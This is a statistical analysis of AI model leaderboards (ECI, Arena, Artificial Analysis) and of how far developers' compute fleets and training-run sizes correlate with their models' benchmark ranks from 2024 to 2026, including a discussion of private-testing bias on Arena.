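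Models get a high ECI score by doing well on hard benchmarks across a wide range of subjects. ECI is well suited to testing whether compute decides quality because its calculation uses no information about compute, unlike the imputed training-compute figures for many closed models. However, some of the benchmark scores come from the developers, and the error bars don't show whether a developer trained its model with particular benchmarks in mind.

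### The Artificial Analysis index: a weighted average

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs the same tests on every model and averages the results into an index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the index, which has nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Each test counts for 5% to 15% of the total. One of the 15% tests gives models business projects with thousands of source files, and another requires them to change open-source software. The index therefore rewards the ability to complete long pieces of work much more than Arena's main leaderboard does.

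Some of the tests are small. The science category includes 70 tasks that together make up 15% of the index, so each task is worth about 0.2 points, and a model that solves five more than its rival gains a full point. AI models, including some from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, grade some of the work. Artificial Analysis uses panels of three graders to reduce any bias towards a grader's own developer.

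METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, instead measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. According to Epoch AI, progress sped up in 2024 on both this measure and ECI.

### When the error bars overlap

In August 2026, Epoch AI's ECI table listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 points (90% interval 158.4 to 170.3) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 161.0 (158.2 to 169.2). The 0.3-point gap is much smaller than the intervals, which are at least 11 points wide, and would amount to at most about 1.5 percentage points on ARC-AGI.

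Comparing the two intervals can be misleading, though, because the errors are partly shared. Both models are well above 150, the higher of the two fixed points. If the fit stretches the top of the scale too far, both scores will be too high, but their order won't change. In the August table, GPT-5 had an interval of 147.3 to 156.3, although its score is 150 by definition. In the table Epoch AI used on September 1, GPT-5 no longer had an interval, and GPT-5.5 Pro's was half as wide as before.

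The uncertainty in the gap between models A and B is

σ_gap = √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B)

where σ_A and σ_B are the standard errors of the two scores and r is the correlation between the errors. If the narrowing came entirely from removing shared error, r was about 0.7 in the August table. Assuming that the errors follow bell curves, the table gives these chances:

| Comparison | Gap | Independent errors | r = 0.7 |
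|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro ahead of Claude Fable 5 | 0.3 | 52% | 54% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 | 90% | 99% |

Because the scores share errors, the larger gap is much more certain than the overlapping intervals suggest, but the smaller gap is only slightly more certain. By September 1, Claude Fable 5 had taken the top spot from GPT-5.5 Pro, 162.5 to 161.7.

Close results like this are normal. According to the September table, a new model took first place 17 times between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and June 2026. The new leader's interval was entirely above the old leader's only twice, when OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1, took the lead.

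Arena now publishes the uncertainty in its ranks as well as in its scores. Next to each rank, Arena gives a "rank spread" from the best to the worst rank that the model could have:

- The best rank is 1 plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above the model's own.
- The worst rank is 1 plus the number of models whose upper ends are above the model's lower end.

Under this rule, Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models in the September ECI table could rank anywhere from first to third among the five developers, Google's from first to fifth, and xAI's and Meta's from third to fifth. The rule is too cautious, because it assumes that one model is at the top of its interval while its rivals are at the bottom of theirs. Even if the errors are independent, there is about a 99% chance that Anthropic's best model was ahead of Google's, and about a 98% chance that OpenAI's was. So Anthropic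 and OpenAI were fairly clearly ahead of the other three, but the order within each group was uncertain.

As with FutureSearch's ranks, swapping two such neighbours can change the rank correlation with compute by up to 0.4, even if the gap between them is well within the error bars.

### How long a lead lasts

GPT-4 led ECI for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. According to Epoch AI, the next-longest lead was o1's, at 98 days, and the median lead since GPT-4 has been about seven weeks.

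Published counts of the changes differ by one. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models including Claude 3 Opus, which makes 17 changes in total and 16 after Claude 3 Opus took the lead. The September table also yields 17 leaders after GPT-4, but its list must differ from Epoch AI's because it ends with Claude Fable 5, while Epoch AI's earlier analysis still had GPT-5.5 Pro in the lead. The release dates in the September table give a median of 48 days, which confirms the seven-week figure.

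In eight of the 17 changes of leader, OpenAI overtook one of its own models, so the lead passed from one developer to another only nine times. OpenAI had the top model on about 86% of the days from GPT-4's release to June 9, 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Google and Anthropic led on the remaining days, and Meta and xAI never led. OpenAI's lead therefore lasted much longer than the seven-week median suggests, although it was often small. Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, and says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

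### Private testing on Arena

Arena's ratings are also less reliable if developers can choose which results the public sees. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million Arena votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some developers privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025.

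Choosing the best of several noisy results raises the score even when the models are identical. To show this, the team submitted two copies of the same model under different names. The copies received 1,052 and 1,069 points, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, or a standard error of roughly 10. The best of 27 identical copies measured that precisely would, on average, score about 20 points above the true rating.

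LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the two copies' intervals overlapped, so their scores were consistent with each other. That is correct, but the advantage comes from picking whichever copy scored higher by chance. LMArena's stronger argument was that this advantage shrinks as a model collects new votes after its release. It estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes.

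Singh and colleagues' simulations suggested much larger gains, but their paper reports about 100 points from 10 versions and about 50 points from 20, which is hard to reconcile. LMArena pointed out that the result depends on how much the simulated versions differ in quality, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. The team also tested two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. When versions differ in quality, some of the gain lasts, and the developer ends up with the version that Arena's voters like best, though it may not be the best at other tasks.

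Developers also receive data from Arena. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with openly available weights had together received 29.7%. LMArena replied that open models had a share of 40.9%, and that the paper had left many of them out. Adding the 8.9% that the paper gives for fully open-source models brings its total for open models to 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

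To test how much Arena data helps, the team trained a model with different proportions of it. Raising the proportion from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge. LMArena argued that ArenaHard doesn't represent live voting. The added data hardly improved the model's performance on other tasks, so the experiment is better evidence that a developer can tune a model to Arena's prompts than that Arena data makes models better in general.

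Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena, and the paper acknowledges this. LMArena denied favouring anyone and said that all developers could test as many versions as its systems had room for. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark the scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that LMArena had not addressed cherry-picking in its first public reply.

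LMArena acknowledged that larger developers submit more models because they develop more. A developer with a lot of compute can train more versions to choose from. So even if Arena treats all developers equally, its testing process might create some link between compute and rank that wouldn't appear on other leaderboards.

### Settings, release dates and unreleased models

Many models can be set to spend more time on a question, and they usually score better when they do. OpenAI's "Pro" models use more computing power for each answer. In the August table, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 2.7 points higher than the standard GPT-5.5, while its lead over Claude Fable 5 was much smaller. Without the Pro version, OpenAI would have been second. Some of a developer's rank may therefore come from the computing power it uses to answer questions, which a comparison with training compute would miss.

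The leaderboards handle effort settings differently. Epoch AI gives each model one score, so its table lists GPT-5.5 at low effort and at very high effort with the same 158.6 points. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* has separate entries for Claude Opus 5 at "high" and "max" effort. When developers are ranked by their best entry, a developer with more entries has more chances of a lucky score.

Release dates can also change the order. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a developer that releases its model three weeks after a rival could expect to score about 0.8 points higher from general progress alone. Meta was ahead of xAI on ECI on July 7, 2026. xAI moved ahead the next day with Grok 4.5, and Meta moved back ahead the day after that with Muse Spark 1.1. xAI passed Meta again in August. These changes are weak evidence about either company's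 computing power.

Leaderboards mostly cover models the public can use, and developers may have better ones they haven't released. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on December 20, 2024, three days after it released o1, but didn't release o3 until April 2025. If models were ranked from the day they were announced, o1's lead might have lasted three days instead of 98, although the announced version of o3 may not have scored the same as the released one.

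In June 2026, Anthropic led OpenAI on the Artificial Analysis index by either five points or one, depending on whether Claude Fable 5 is counted. That model had been released and had 60 points, but it was temporarily unavailable. Among available models, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 first with 56, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 55.

### Revisions and disagreements

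Organisations that run leaderboards often change them. Artificial Analysis replaces its older tests with harder ones as models master them. VentureBeat reported that version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index dropped three well-known benchmarks that AI companies often cited in their marketing. Scores from different versions of the index therefore can't be compared directly.

Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from ordinary chat sessions that it turns into contests between two models. These votes favoured the model on the left, and any model from the same developer as the one that had answered earlier in the conversation. Arena corrected for both biases. In July it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four specialised leaderboards, using only votes from July 1 onwards.

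Epoch AI says that updates to ECI rarely change the rankings much, but a small change can reverse a close result. In an ECI table that included models up to December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. By August 2026, GPT-5.2 was 0.3 points ahead, although these were the same two models.

Two leaderboards can also disagree at about the same time. On August 6, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 first with 63 points. In the ECI table of September 1, Claude Opus 5 was third with 161.6, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. All three were within a point of each other on ECI, so the disagreement may be little more than noise. The two indexes also use different tests. In addition, Artificial Analysis had tested Claude Fable 5 in a setup that could fall back on the older Claude Opus 4.8, which may have lowered Fable 5's score.

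Anthropic came first on both leaderboards in that case. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro narrowly led the August ECI table, while Artificial Analysis (2026) had Anthropic one point ahead in mid-July, with 60 for Claude Fable 5 and 59 for OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had the most compute at the time, then the developer with the most compute had the best model on ECI but not on the Artificial Analysis index.

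## Developers' total compute against their best models, 2024 to 2026

On December 31, 2025, the five developers ranked in almost the same order by fleet size as by best model, with a rank correlation (ρ) of 0.9. On July 31 of that year, ρ was only 0.1. Compute is unlikely to have become decisive in five months, and both results depend heavily on the date, fleet estimates and leaderboard used.

Unless otherwise noted, the comparisons below use Epoch AI's ECI table of September 1, 2026. Each developer's model rank is based on the highest-scoring model it had released by the given date. The fleet ranks are based on Epoch AI's median estimates for the ends of 2024 and 2025. With five developers, n(n² − 1) is 120, so ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/120.

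### Fleets at the end of 2024

The table shows developers' fleets in December 2024 and their best models at that time and seven months later. The number after each model is its ECI score, with the model rank in brackets.

| Developer | Fleet rank | Best model, Dec 31, 2024 | d² | Best model, July 31, 2025 | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 135.2 (2) | 1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 145.8 (3) | 4 |
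| OpenAI | 2 | o1, 142.7 (1) | 1 | o3-pro, 147.5 (1) | 1 |
| Meta | 3 | Llama 3.1 405B, 129.0 (5) | 4 | Llama 4 Maverick, 133.0 (5) | 4 |
| Anthropic | 4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 134.3 (3) | 1 | Claude Opus 4, 143.0 (4) | 0 |
| xAI | 5 | Grok 2, 130.8 (4) | 1 | Grok 4, 146.9 (2) | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 8 for December and 18 for July:

- December 2024: ρ = 1 − (6 × 8)/120 = 0.6
- July 2025: ρ = 1 − (6 × 18)/120 = 0.1

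xAI alone accounts for half of the July total, because it had the smallest fleet and the second-best model. It had held second place for only three weeks. On July 8, the day before xAI released Grok 4, its best model was Grok 3 mini with 141.0 points, and ρ was still 0.6.

Single releases moved ρ up and down throughout 2025, although the fleet ranks in the calculation stayed the same:

| From | Release | Effect on the model ranks | ρ |
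|---|---|---|---|
| January 1 | | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta | 0.6 |
| February 24 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic passes Google | 0.3 |
| March 31 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google takes first place | 0.7 |
| April 16 | o3 | OpenAI takes first place back | 0.6 |
| July 9 | Grok 4 | xAI rises to second | 0.1 |
| September 29 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic rises to second, Google is fourth | −0.1 |
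| November 18 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google takes first place | 0.7 |
| December 11 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI takes first place back | 0.6 |

The average for the year, weighted by the number of days, is 0.37. This is probably a fairer summary than the figure for any single date, though it also depends on which release dates are used. The ECI table lists Grok 3 from April 9, but xAI announced it in February. Counting it from the announcement lowers the average to 0.33.

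### Fleets at the end of 2025

A year later OpenAI had passed Google in Epoch AI's medians, and Anthropic had passed Meta. This order agrees much better with the models:

| Developer | Fleet rank | Best model, Dec 31, 2025 | d² | Best model, June 30, 2026 | d² | Best model, Aug 13, 2026 | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.1 (1) | 0 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 (2) | 1 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 (2) | 1 |
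| Google DeepMind | 2 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.1 (2) | 0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 154.6 (3) | 1 | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 157.1 (3) | 1 |
| Anthropic | 3 | Claude Opus 4.5, 150.0 (3) | 0 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 (1) | 4 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 (1) | 4 |
| Meta | 4 | Llama 4 Maverick, 133.0 (5) | 1 | Muse Spark, 152.6 (4) | 0 | Muse Spark 1.2, 155.2 (5) | 1 |
| xAI | 5 | Grok 4, 146.9 (4) | 1 | Grok 4.20, 152.1 (5) | 0 | Grok 4.6, 156.2 (4) | 1 |

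The three sums are 2, 6 and 8:

- December 2025: ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/120 = 0.9
- June 2026: ρ = 1 − (6 × 6)/120 = 0.7
- August 2026: ρ = 1 − (6 × 8)/120 = 0.6

The June result depends on which version of ECI one uses. When Epoch AI first scored Claude Fable 5, in June, it put the model ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160, according to ProPakistani. In Epoch AI's August table, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead by 0.3 points, which would make ρ 0.9. The lead went from Anthropic to OpenAI and back within three months only because Epoch AI revised the scores.

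ρ averaged 0.8 from January 1 to August 13, 2026, but its value on a single date can be unrepresentative because one model release can change it substantially. On August 4, ρ was 0.7. Meta released Muse Spark 1.2 the next day and passed Google, which lowered ρ to 0.5. On August 12, xAI released Grok 4.6 and passed both Meta and Google. Google then had the second-largest fleet but the fifth-best model, and ρ fell to 0.1. Google returned to third place when it released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, and ρ rose to 0.6.

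### Changing the lag

The December 2025 fleets are too recent to compare fairly with that month's models. Using the December 2024 fleets gives a ρ of 0.6 instead of 0.9, because the models ranked in the same order at the end of 2025 as a year earlier.

Something in between is more realistic. If every fleet grew at a steady percentage rate during 2025, the fleets in the middle of the year were:

| Developer | Estimated fleet, mid-2025 (H100e) |
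|---|---|
| OpenAI | 818,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 815,000 |
| Anthropic | 499,000 |
| Meta | 497,000 |
| xAI | 359,000 |

OpenAI and Google are practically tied in the fleet estimates, and so are Anthropic and Meta. Depending on how one breaks the two ties, ρ for the models of December 2025 ranges from 0.6 to 0.9. So with a lag of about six months, the estimates are too rough to distinguish a moderate correlation from a very strong one.

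A high correlation between fleets and models isn't evidence that the fleets produced the models. The fleets of December 2025 also have a correlation of 0.9 with the best models of December 2024, which developers can't have trained on chips that arrived a year later. The fleets of December 2024 have a correlation of only 0.6 with the same models. A good model may have helped its developer raise money for chips, or the model and the chips may both come from something else, such as a strong research team.

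### Chance, missing developers and uncertain fleets

Five of the 120 possible orders give a ρ of 0.9 or more: the perfect match and the four orders that swap two neighbours. The probability that a random order would give a ρ this high is therefore 4.2%, or 8.3% if one also counts the five orders with a ρ of −0.9 or less.

Even 4.2% is too low if someone picks the comparison after seeing the results. The tables above contain five comparisons, and the longer lag for December 2025 makes six. If the six were independent, the chance that at least one would reach 0.9 by luck would be about 23%. They overlap a great deal, so the actual chance is between 4% and 23%.

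Leaving out one of the five developers at a time shows that the correlation can change substantially with a single company. For July 2025, ρ is −0.4 without OpenAI and 0.6 without xAI. For June 2026, it rises to 1.0 without Anthropic, because the other four developers' best models ranked in the same order as the sizes of their fleets, but falls to 0.4 without Meta or without xAI.

The fleet sizes themselves are uncertain too. To allow for this, one can draw each fleet at random from its interval many times and average the resulting values of ρ. With five developers, the average can be calculated without a simulation, because the formula for ρ simplifies to

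ρ = (S − 45) / 10

where S is the sum of each developer's fleet rank multiplied by its model rank. The average of S depends only on the average fleet ranks. A developer's average rank is 1 plus the probabilities that each of the others had a larger fleet. Using the same lognormal curves as before, with independent errors, the average fleet ranks at the end of 2025 are 1.52 for OpenAI, 1.96 for Google, 3.03 for Anthropic, 3.58 for Meta and 4.92 for xAI. For the models of December 2025 this gives

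S = 1 × 1.52 + 2 × 1.96 + 3 × 3.03 + 4 × 4.92 + 5 × 3.58 ≈ 52.1

and an average ρ of about 0.7. The table shows all the results together:

| Fleets | Models | ρ from the medians | Random orders that do at least as well | ρ without one developer | Average ρ with redrawn fleets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | December 2024 | 0.6 | 21 of 120 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.57 |
| End of 2024 | July 2025 | 0.1 | 57 of 120 | −0.4 to 0.6 | 0.30 |
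| End of 2024 | December 2025 | 0.6 | 21 of 120 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.57 |
| End of 2025 | December 2025 | 0.9 | 5 of 120 | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.71 |
| End of 2025 | June 2026 | 0.7 | 14 of 120 | 0.4 to 1.0 | 0.58 |
| End of 2025 | August 2026 | 0.6 | 21 of 120 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.45 |

Redrawing the fleet sizes brings the high and low results closer together. The change is especially large for July 2025 because Meta, Anthropic and xAI had fleets of nearly the same size at the end of 2024. If Google and OpenAI had the two largest fleets, there are twelve possible orders for the five developers, with values of ρ from 0.1 to 0.9. The order of the median fleet sizes gives the lowest value, so 0.1 probably understates how closely the ranking by fleet size matched the ranking by model.

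The model ranks are also uncertain. In July 2025, Grok 4 was only 1.1 ECI points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. If that order is wrong, ρ was 0.5.

### Sizes of gaps and growth

Ranks don't show how large the gaps between developers were. In December 2025, Meta ranked one place below xAI but trailed it by nearly 14 ECI points, whereas Google trailed OpenAI by only two. When Epoch AI launched ECI, it found that five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. By that rule, Grok 4 could handle tasks about seven times as long as Llama 4 Maverick, although xAI had less total compute than Meta.

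The Pearson correlation takes the size of the gaps into account. The correlation between the logarithm of fleet size and the ECI score is 0.3 for July 2025, 0.5 for December 2025 and 0.6 for June 2026. The near-perfect match of December 2025 looks only moderate on this measure because it reflects how large Meta's shortfall was.

Another test is whether the developers that added compute fastest improved the most. This comparison removes the effect of anything that stays constant about a company, such as an early lead in research.

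| Developer | Fleet growth during 2025 | ECI gain during 2025 | ECI gain from January 1 to August 13, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7-fold | 15.7 | 12.5 |
| OpenAI | 4.5-fold | 12.4 | 6.6 |
| Meta | 4.0-fold | 4.1 | 22.1 |
| Google DeepMind | 3.8-fold | 17.9 | 4.1 |
| xAI | 3.1-fold | 16.2 | 9.2 |

The rank correlation of fleet growth is −0.5 with the gain in the same year and 0.3 with the gain in the following months. Neither is distinguishable from zero, and the growth figures are rough, particularly for Google. A developer that starts far behind can also gain many points by catching up, as Meta did in 2026.

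### What five developers can establish

Comparing individual pairs of developers is more informative than ρ. At the end of 2025, Meta's AI laboratory had about a 92% probability of having more compute than xAI, but its best released model was far worse. OpenAI almost certainly had more compute than Anthropic, but Anthropic took first place six months later, though only by 0.8 points. Even allowing for the error bars, the Meta case is a clear exception, which is enough to refute the strict claim that more compute always means a better model.

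The choice of these five also affects the result. Most of them drew attention because they had leading models, so the comparison leaves out companies that spent heavily on chips without producing strong models. It also leaves out strong developers whose compute is harder to estimate. In the September table, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 157.3 points, slightly more than the best models from Google, Meta and xAI.

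### Another leaderboard

On the Artificial Analysis index, the order in early September 2026 was very different from ECI's. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026) reported that only two models, both from Anthropic, scored higher than Meta's newest. That made Meta second among the developers, but it had been last of the five on ECI three weeks earlier. If OpenAI was third, ρ with the fleets of December 2025 was 0.2 if Google came fourth and −0.1 if xAI did, compared with 0.6 on ECI. However, Muse Spark 1.3 was then in a limited preview for Meta's partners, so a ranking of publicly available models would leave it out.

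Two days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the index, partly to prevent developers from tuning their models to the tests. It added tests of long office projects and long documents, dropped a science test that had become too easy, and gave more weight to questions that developers can't see in advance. On version 5 of the index, in late October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 points, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 50 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had the top five models and Gemini was next, so Meta and xAI were behind all three developers. On this version, ρ is 0.7 if Meta was fourth and 0.6 if xAI was, about the same as on ECI in the summer.

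Developers' rankings can vary widely on narrower tests. Surge AI, which supplies AI training data, tests how often models complete realistic tax work to a high standard. Its *DAYJOB* lists Anthropic's best model at 10.8%, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 at 6%, xAI's Grok 4.7 at 5%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 4.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 3.2%. The rank correlation (ρ) between these scores and the developers' December 2025 fleets is −0.5. This is weak evidence about general quality because the last four scores are close together and tax work is a small part of what these models do.

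### The standings in late 2026

Later ECI scores aren't on the same scale as September's. When Lee ranked GPT-6 Astra first with 166 points in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Claude Fable 5.1 had 164. By October 23, Fable 5.1 had 166, tied with Gemini 4 Argon, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were then tied for first. Epoch AI changed ECI's statistical method on November 4.

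The order of the leading developers is clearer than their exact scores. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 17 report on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which were roughly tied at the top of ECI. Artificial Analysis also ranked an OpenAI model second on its index that month. Google was probably third, since its Gemini 4 Argon was already ahead of Meta and xAI in October. Meta was well behind. Its Muse Wonder had 44 points on November 9, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36 on the Intelligence* (2026). xAI's place relative to Meta is uncertain, since the tax test is a poor guide to it.

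With the fleets of December 2025, this leaves four likely results:

| Model order in November 2026 | ρ |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI | 0.9 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta | 0.8 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI | 0.7 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Meta | 0.6 |

The fleet figures were eleven months old by then, and the order may have changed. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic grew by about 200,000 H100e in the first half of 2026. That growth and the roughly 280,000 H100e at Colossus 1 would have brought Anthropic's fleet to nearly 1.7 million H100e even without other additions, more than Google DeepMind had at the end of 2025. Google's fleet was growing too, so Anthropic may not have passed it. If it did, and nothing else changed, each value in the table would rise by 0.1 or 0.2, and the first order would match the fleet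 order perfectly.

xAI gained chips and rented many of them out. Its parent company, SpaceX, agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October 2026, probably about 280,000 H100e. That is around a quarter of what Epoch AI thought xAI had left in the middle of the year, although SpaceX was also adding capacity.

### Did the largest fleet have the best model?

ρ can be high even when the developer with the most compute doesn't have the best model. In June 2026 ρ was 0.7, but Anthropic had the best model and the third-largest fleet.

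By median estimates, Google had the largest fleet at the end of 2024. It had the best model on ECI for only 39 days of 2025, or 11% of the year, and OpenAI had it for the rest. But there is about a 42% chance that OpenAI's fleet was larger than Google's, in which case the developer with more compute led for 89% of the year. The 2025 record could therefore be strong evidence for or against the claim, depending on which company's fleet was larger, and nobody outside the companies can measure that.

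By median estimate, OpenAI's compute fleet was slightly larger than Google's at the end of 2025. OpenAI had the best model from January 1 to June 8, 2026, and Anthropic had it from then until at least mid-August, so OpenAI led for 71% of the period. In November the two were too close to rank.

Epoch AI's median estimates rank OpenAI and Google as the two developers with the most compute at the end of both 2024 and 2025, and one of them had the best model every day from the start of 2025 until June 8, 2026. The lead changed hands between them several times in 2025, which the yearly compute estimates can't explain. Anthropic took the lead in June 2026. Six months earlier, it had about two-thirds as much compute as OpenAI.

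## Training-run size against benchmark scores, model by model

A final training run uses only a small part of a developer's fleet, so comparing fleets doesn't show whether the largest runs produce the best models. Estimates for individual models are mixed. Across 14 models from 2025, the rank correlation (ρ) between training compute and ECI score is 0.4, and among the six largest runs it is slightly negative. But an MIT study of 809 models attributes 80–90% of the performance of the best models to compute. Much of the disagreement arises because the two sets of models span different ranges of compute and age.

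### Fourteen models from 2025

Epoch AI's ECI table from August 2026 has both a compute estimate and a score for 24 models released in 2025. Some of these are successive versions of one model. DeepSeek, for example, has six entries that all build on DeepSeek-V3. Keeping only the best version of each model leaves 14:

| Model | Developer | Released in 2025 | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI | Compute rank | ECI rank |
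|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | July | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.1 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February | 3.8 × 10^26 | 137.6 | 2 | 11 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139.1 | 3 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February | 3.3 × 10^25 | 141.8 | 5 | 8 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | September | 1.5 × 10^25 | 144.2 | 6 | 6 |
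| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140.6 | 7 | 9 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | July | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.0 | 8 | 5 |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | December | 4.4 × 10^24 | 143.8 | 9 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.6 | 10.5 | 3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.1 | 10.5 | 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | April | 4.1 × 10^24 | 130.5 | 12 | 14 |
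| Gemma 3 27B | Google | March | 2.3 × 10^24 | 131.1 | 13 | 13 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | April | 2.2 × 10^24 | 133.0 | 14 | 12 |

The squared differences between the ranks add up to 272.5:

ρ = 1 − (6 × 272.5) / (14 × 195) = 0.40

The correlation across all 24 versions is 0.41. With 14 models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about 16% of the time.

A straight line fitted to the 14 models rises by only two ECI points for each tenfold increase in compute, about as much as the best ECI score rises in seven weeks. In the same table, the effect is much larger within a single developer's range of models. Meta's first LLaMA models, from 2023, gained about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute between the smallest and the largest, and its Llama 3.1 models, from 2024, gained about nine. Scaling laws predict this pattern, but differences in training recipe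 hide most of the effect across developers.

The positive correlation also depends on the three models at the bottom of the table, the two Llama 4 models and Gemma 3. Without them, ρ is −0.2. Among the six models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, ρ is −0.14, though it would be 0.2 with the lower of Epoch AI's conflicting estimates for GPT-4.5.

The clearest reversal came in February 2025, when three American developers announced models within ten days. GPT-4.5 had the most training compute, slightly more than Grok 3 and over ten times as much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their ECI scores are in the opposite order, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet highest and GPT-4.5 lowest. Three models would line up this way by chance one time in six, and the error bars of Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet overlap, so the order isn't certain. But even if those two tied, Grok 3 would have used roughly ten times the compute without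 scoring higher.

### Release dates and reasoning

Several of the largest runs in the table are among the oldest. Developers announced GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 in February 2025, while most of the Chinese models came out in the second half of the year and benefited from newer methods. Release date, which has a rank correlation of 0.61 with ECI, predicts the scores better than compute does.

A partial correlation estimates how closely compute and score would agree among models of the same age:

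ρ(compute, score | date) = (0.40 − (−0.24 × 0.61)) / √((1 − 0.24²)(1 − 0.61²)) ≈ 0.7

Here −0.24 is the correlation between compute and release date, which is negative because the larger runs tended to come earlier. After allowing for age, the link between compute and quality looks fairly strong. The adjusted correlation falls to 0.6 if Grok 3 is dated to April, as in the ECI table, and to about 0.3 without the three lowest-scoring models. The raw figure of 0.4 is therefore probably too low, but 14 models are too few to say by how much.

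Reasoning also affects the scores without showing up in the compute estimates. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B with the same estimated training compute. The "Thinking" version, a reasoning model, scored 145.0, and the ordinary version scored 139.0. At the rate the Llama 3.1 models' scores rose with compute, a six-point gain would take more than four times the compute. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 are ordinary models, whereas GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet can reason at length.

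*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses the hypothesis that a developer could halve a model's training compute, double the compute it uses to answer, and get the same performance. If this were exactly right, a model with a tenth of a rival's training compute could match it by using ten times as much compute per answer. But the tradeoff may not hold over such a wide range.

### Models without a compute estimate

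The table leaves out most of the best models of 2025 because Epoch AI's ECI table has no training compute for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, or any Claude model from Claude 4 to Claude 4.5. Epoch AI's separate list of large models has speculative estimates for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The only Google model in the table is Gemma 3, a small open-weight model. All eight of the smaller runs produced open-weight models, whose developers usually publish enough to calculate the compute.

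The correlation leaves out GPT-5.2 (153.8 points), Gemini 3 Pro (153.4) and Claude Opus 4.5 (149.6), each of which likely took more than 10^25 FLOP, given their developers' resources. On that assumption, adding them would raise ρ from 0.40 to 0.66 if all three runs were larger than Grok 4's, and lower it to 0.34 if all three were smaller than Qwen3-Max's. Leaving them out has therefore probably made the correlation look weaker than it was.

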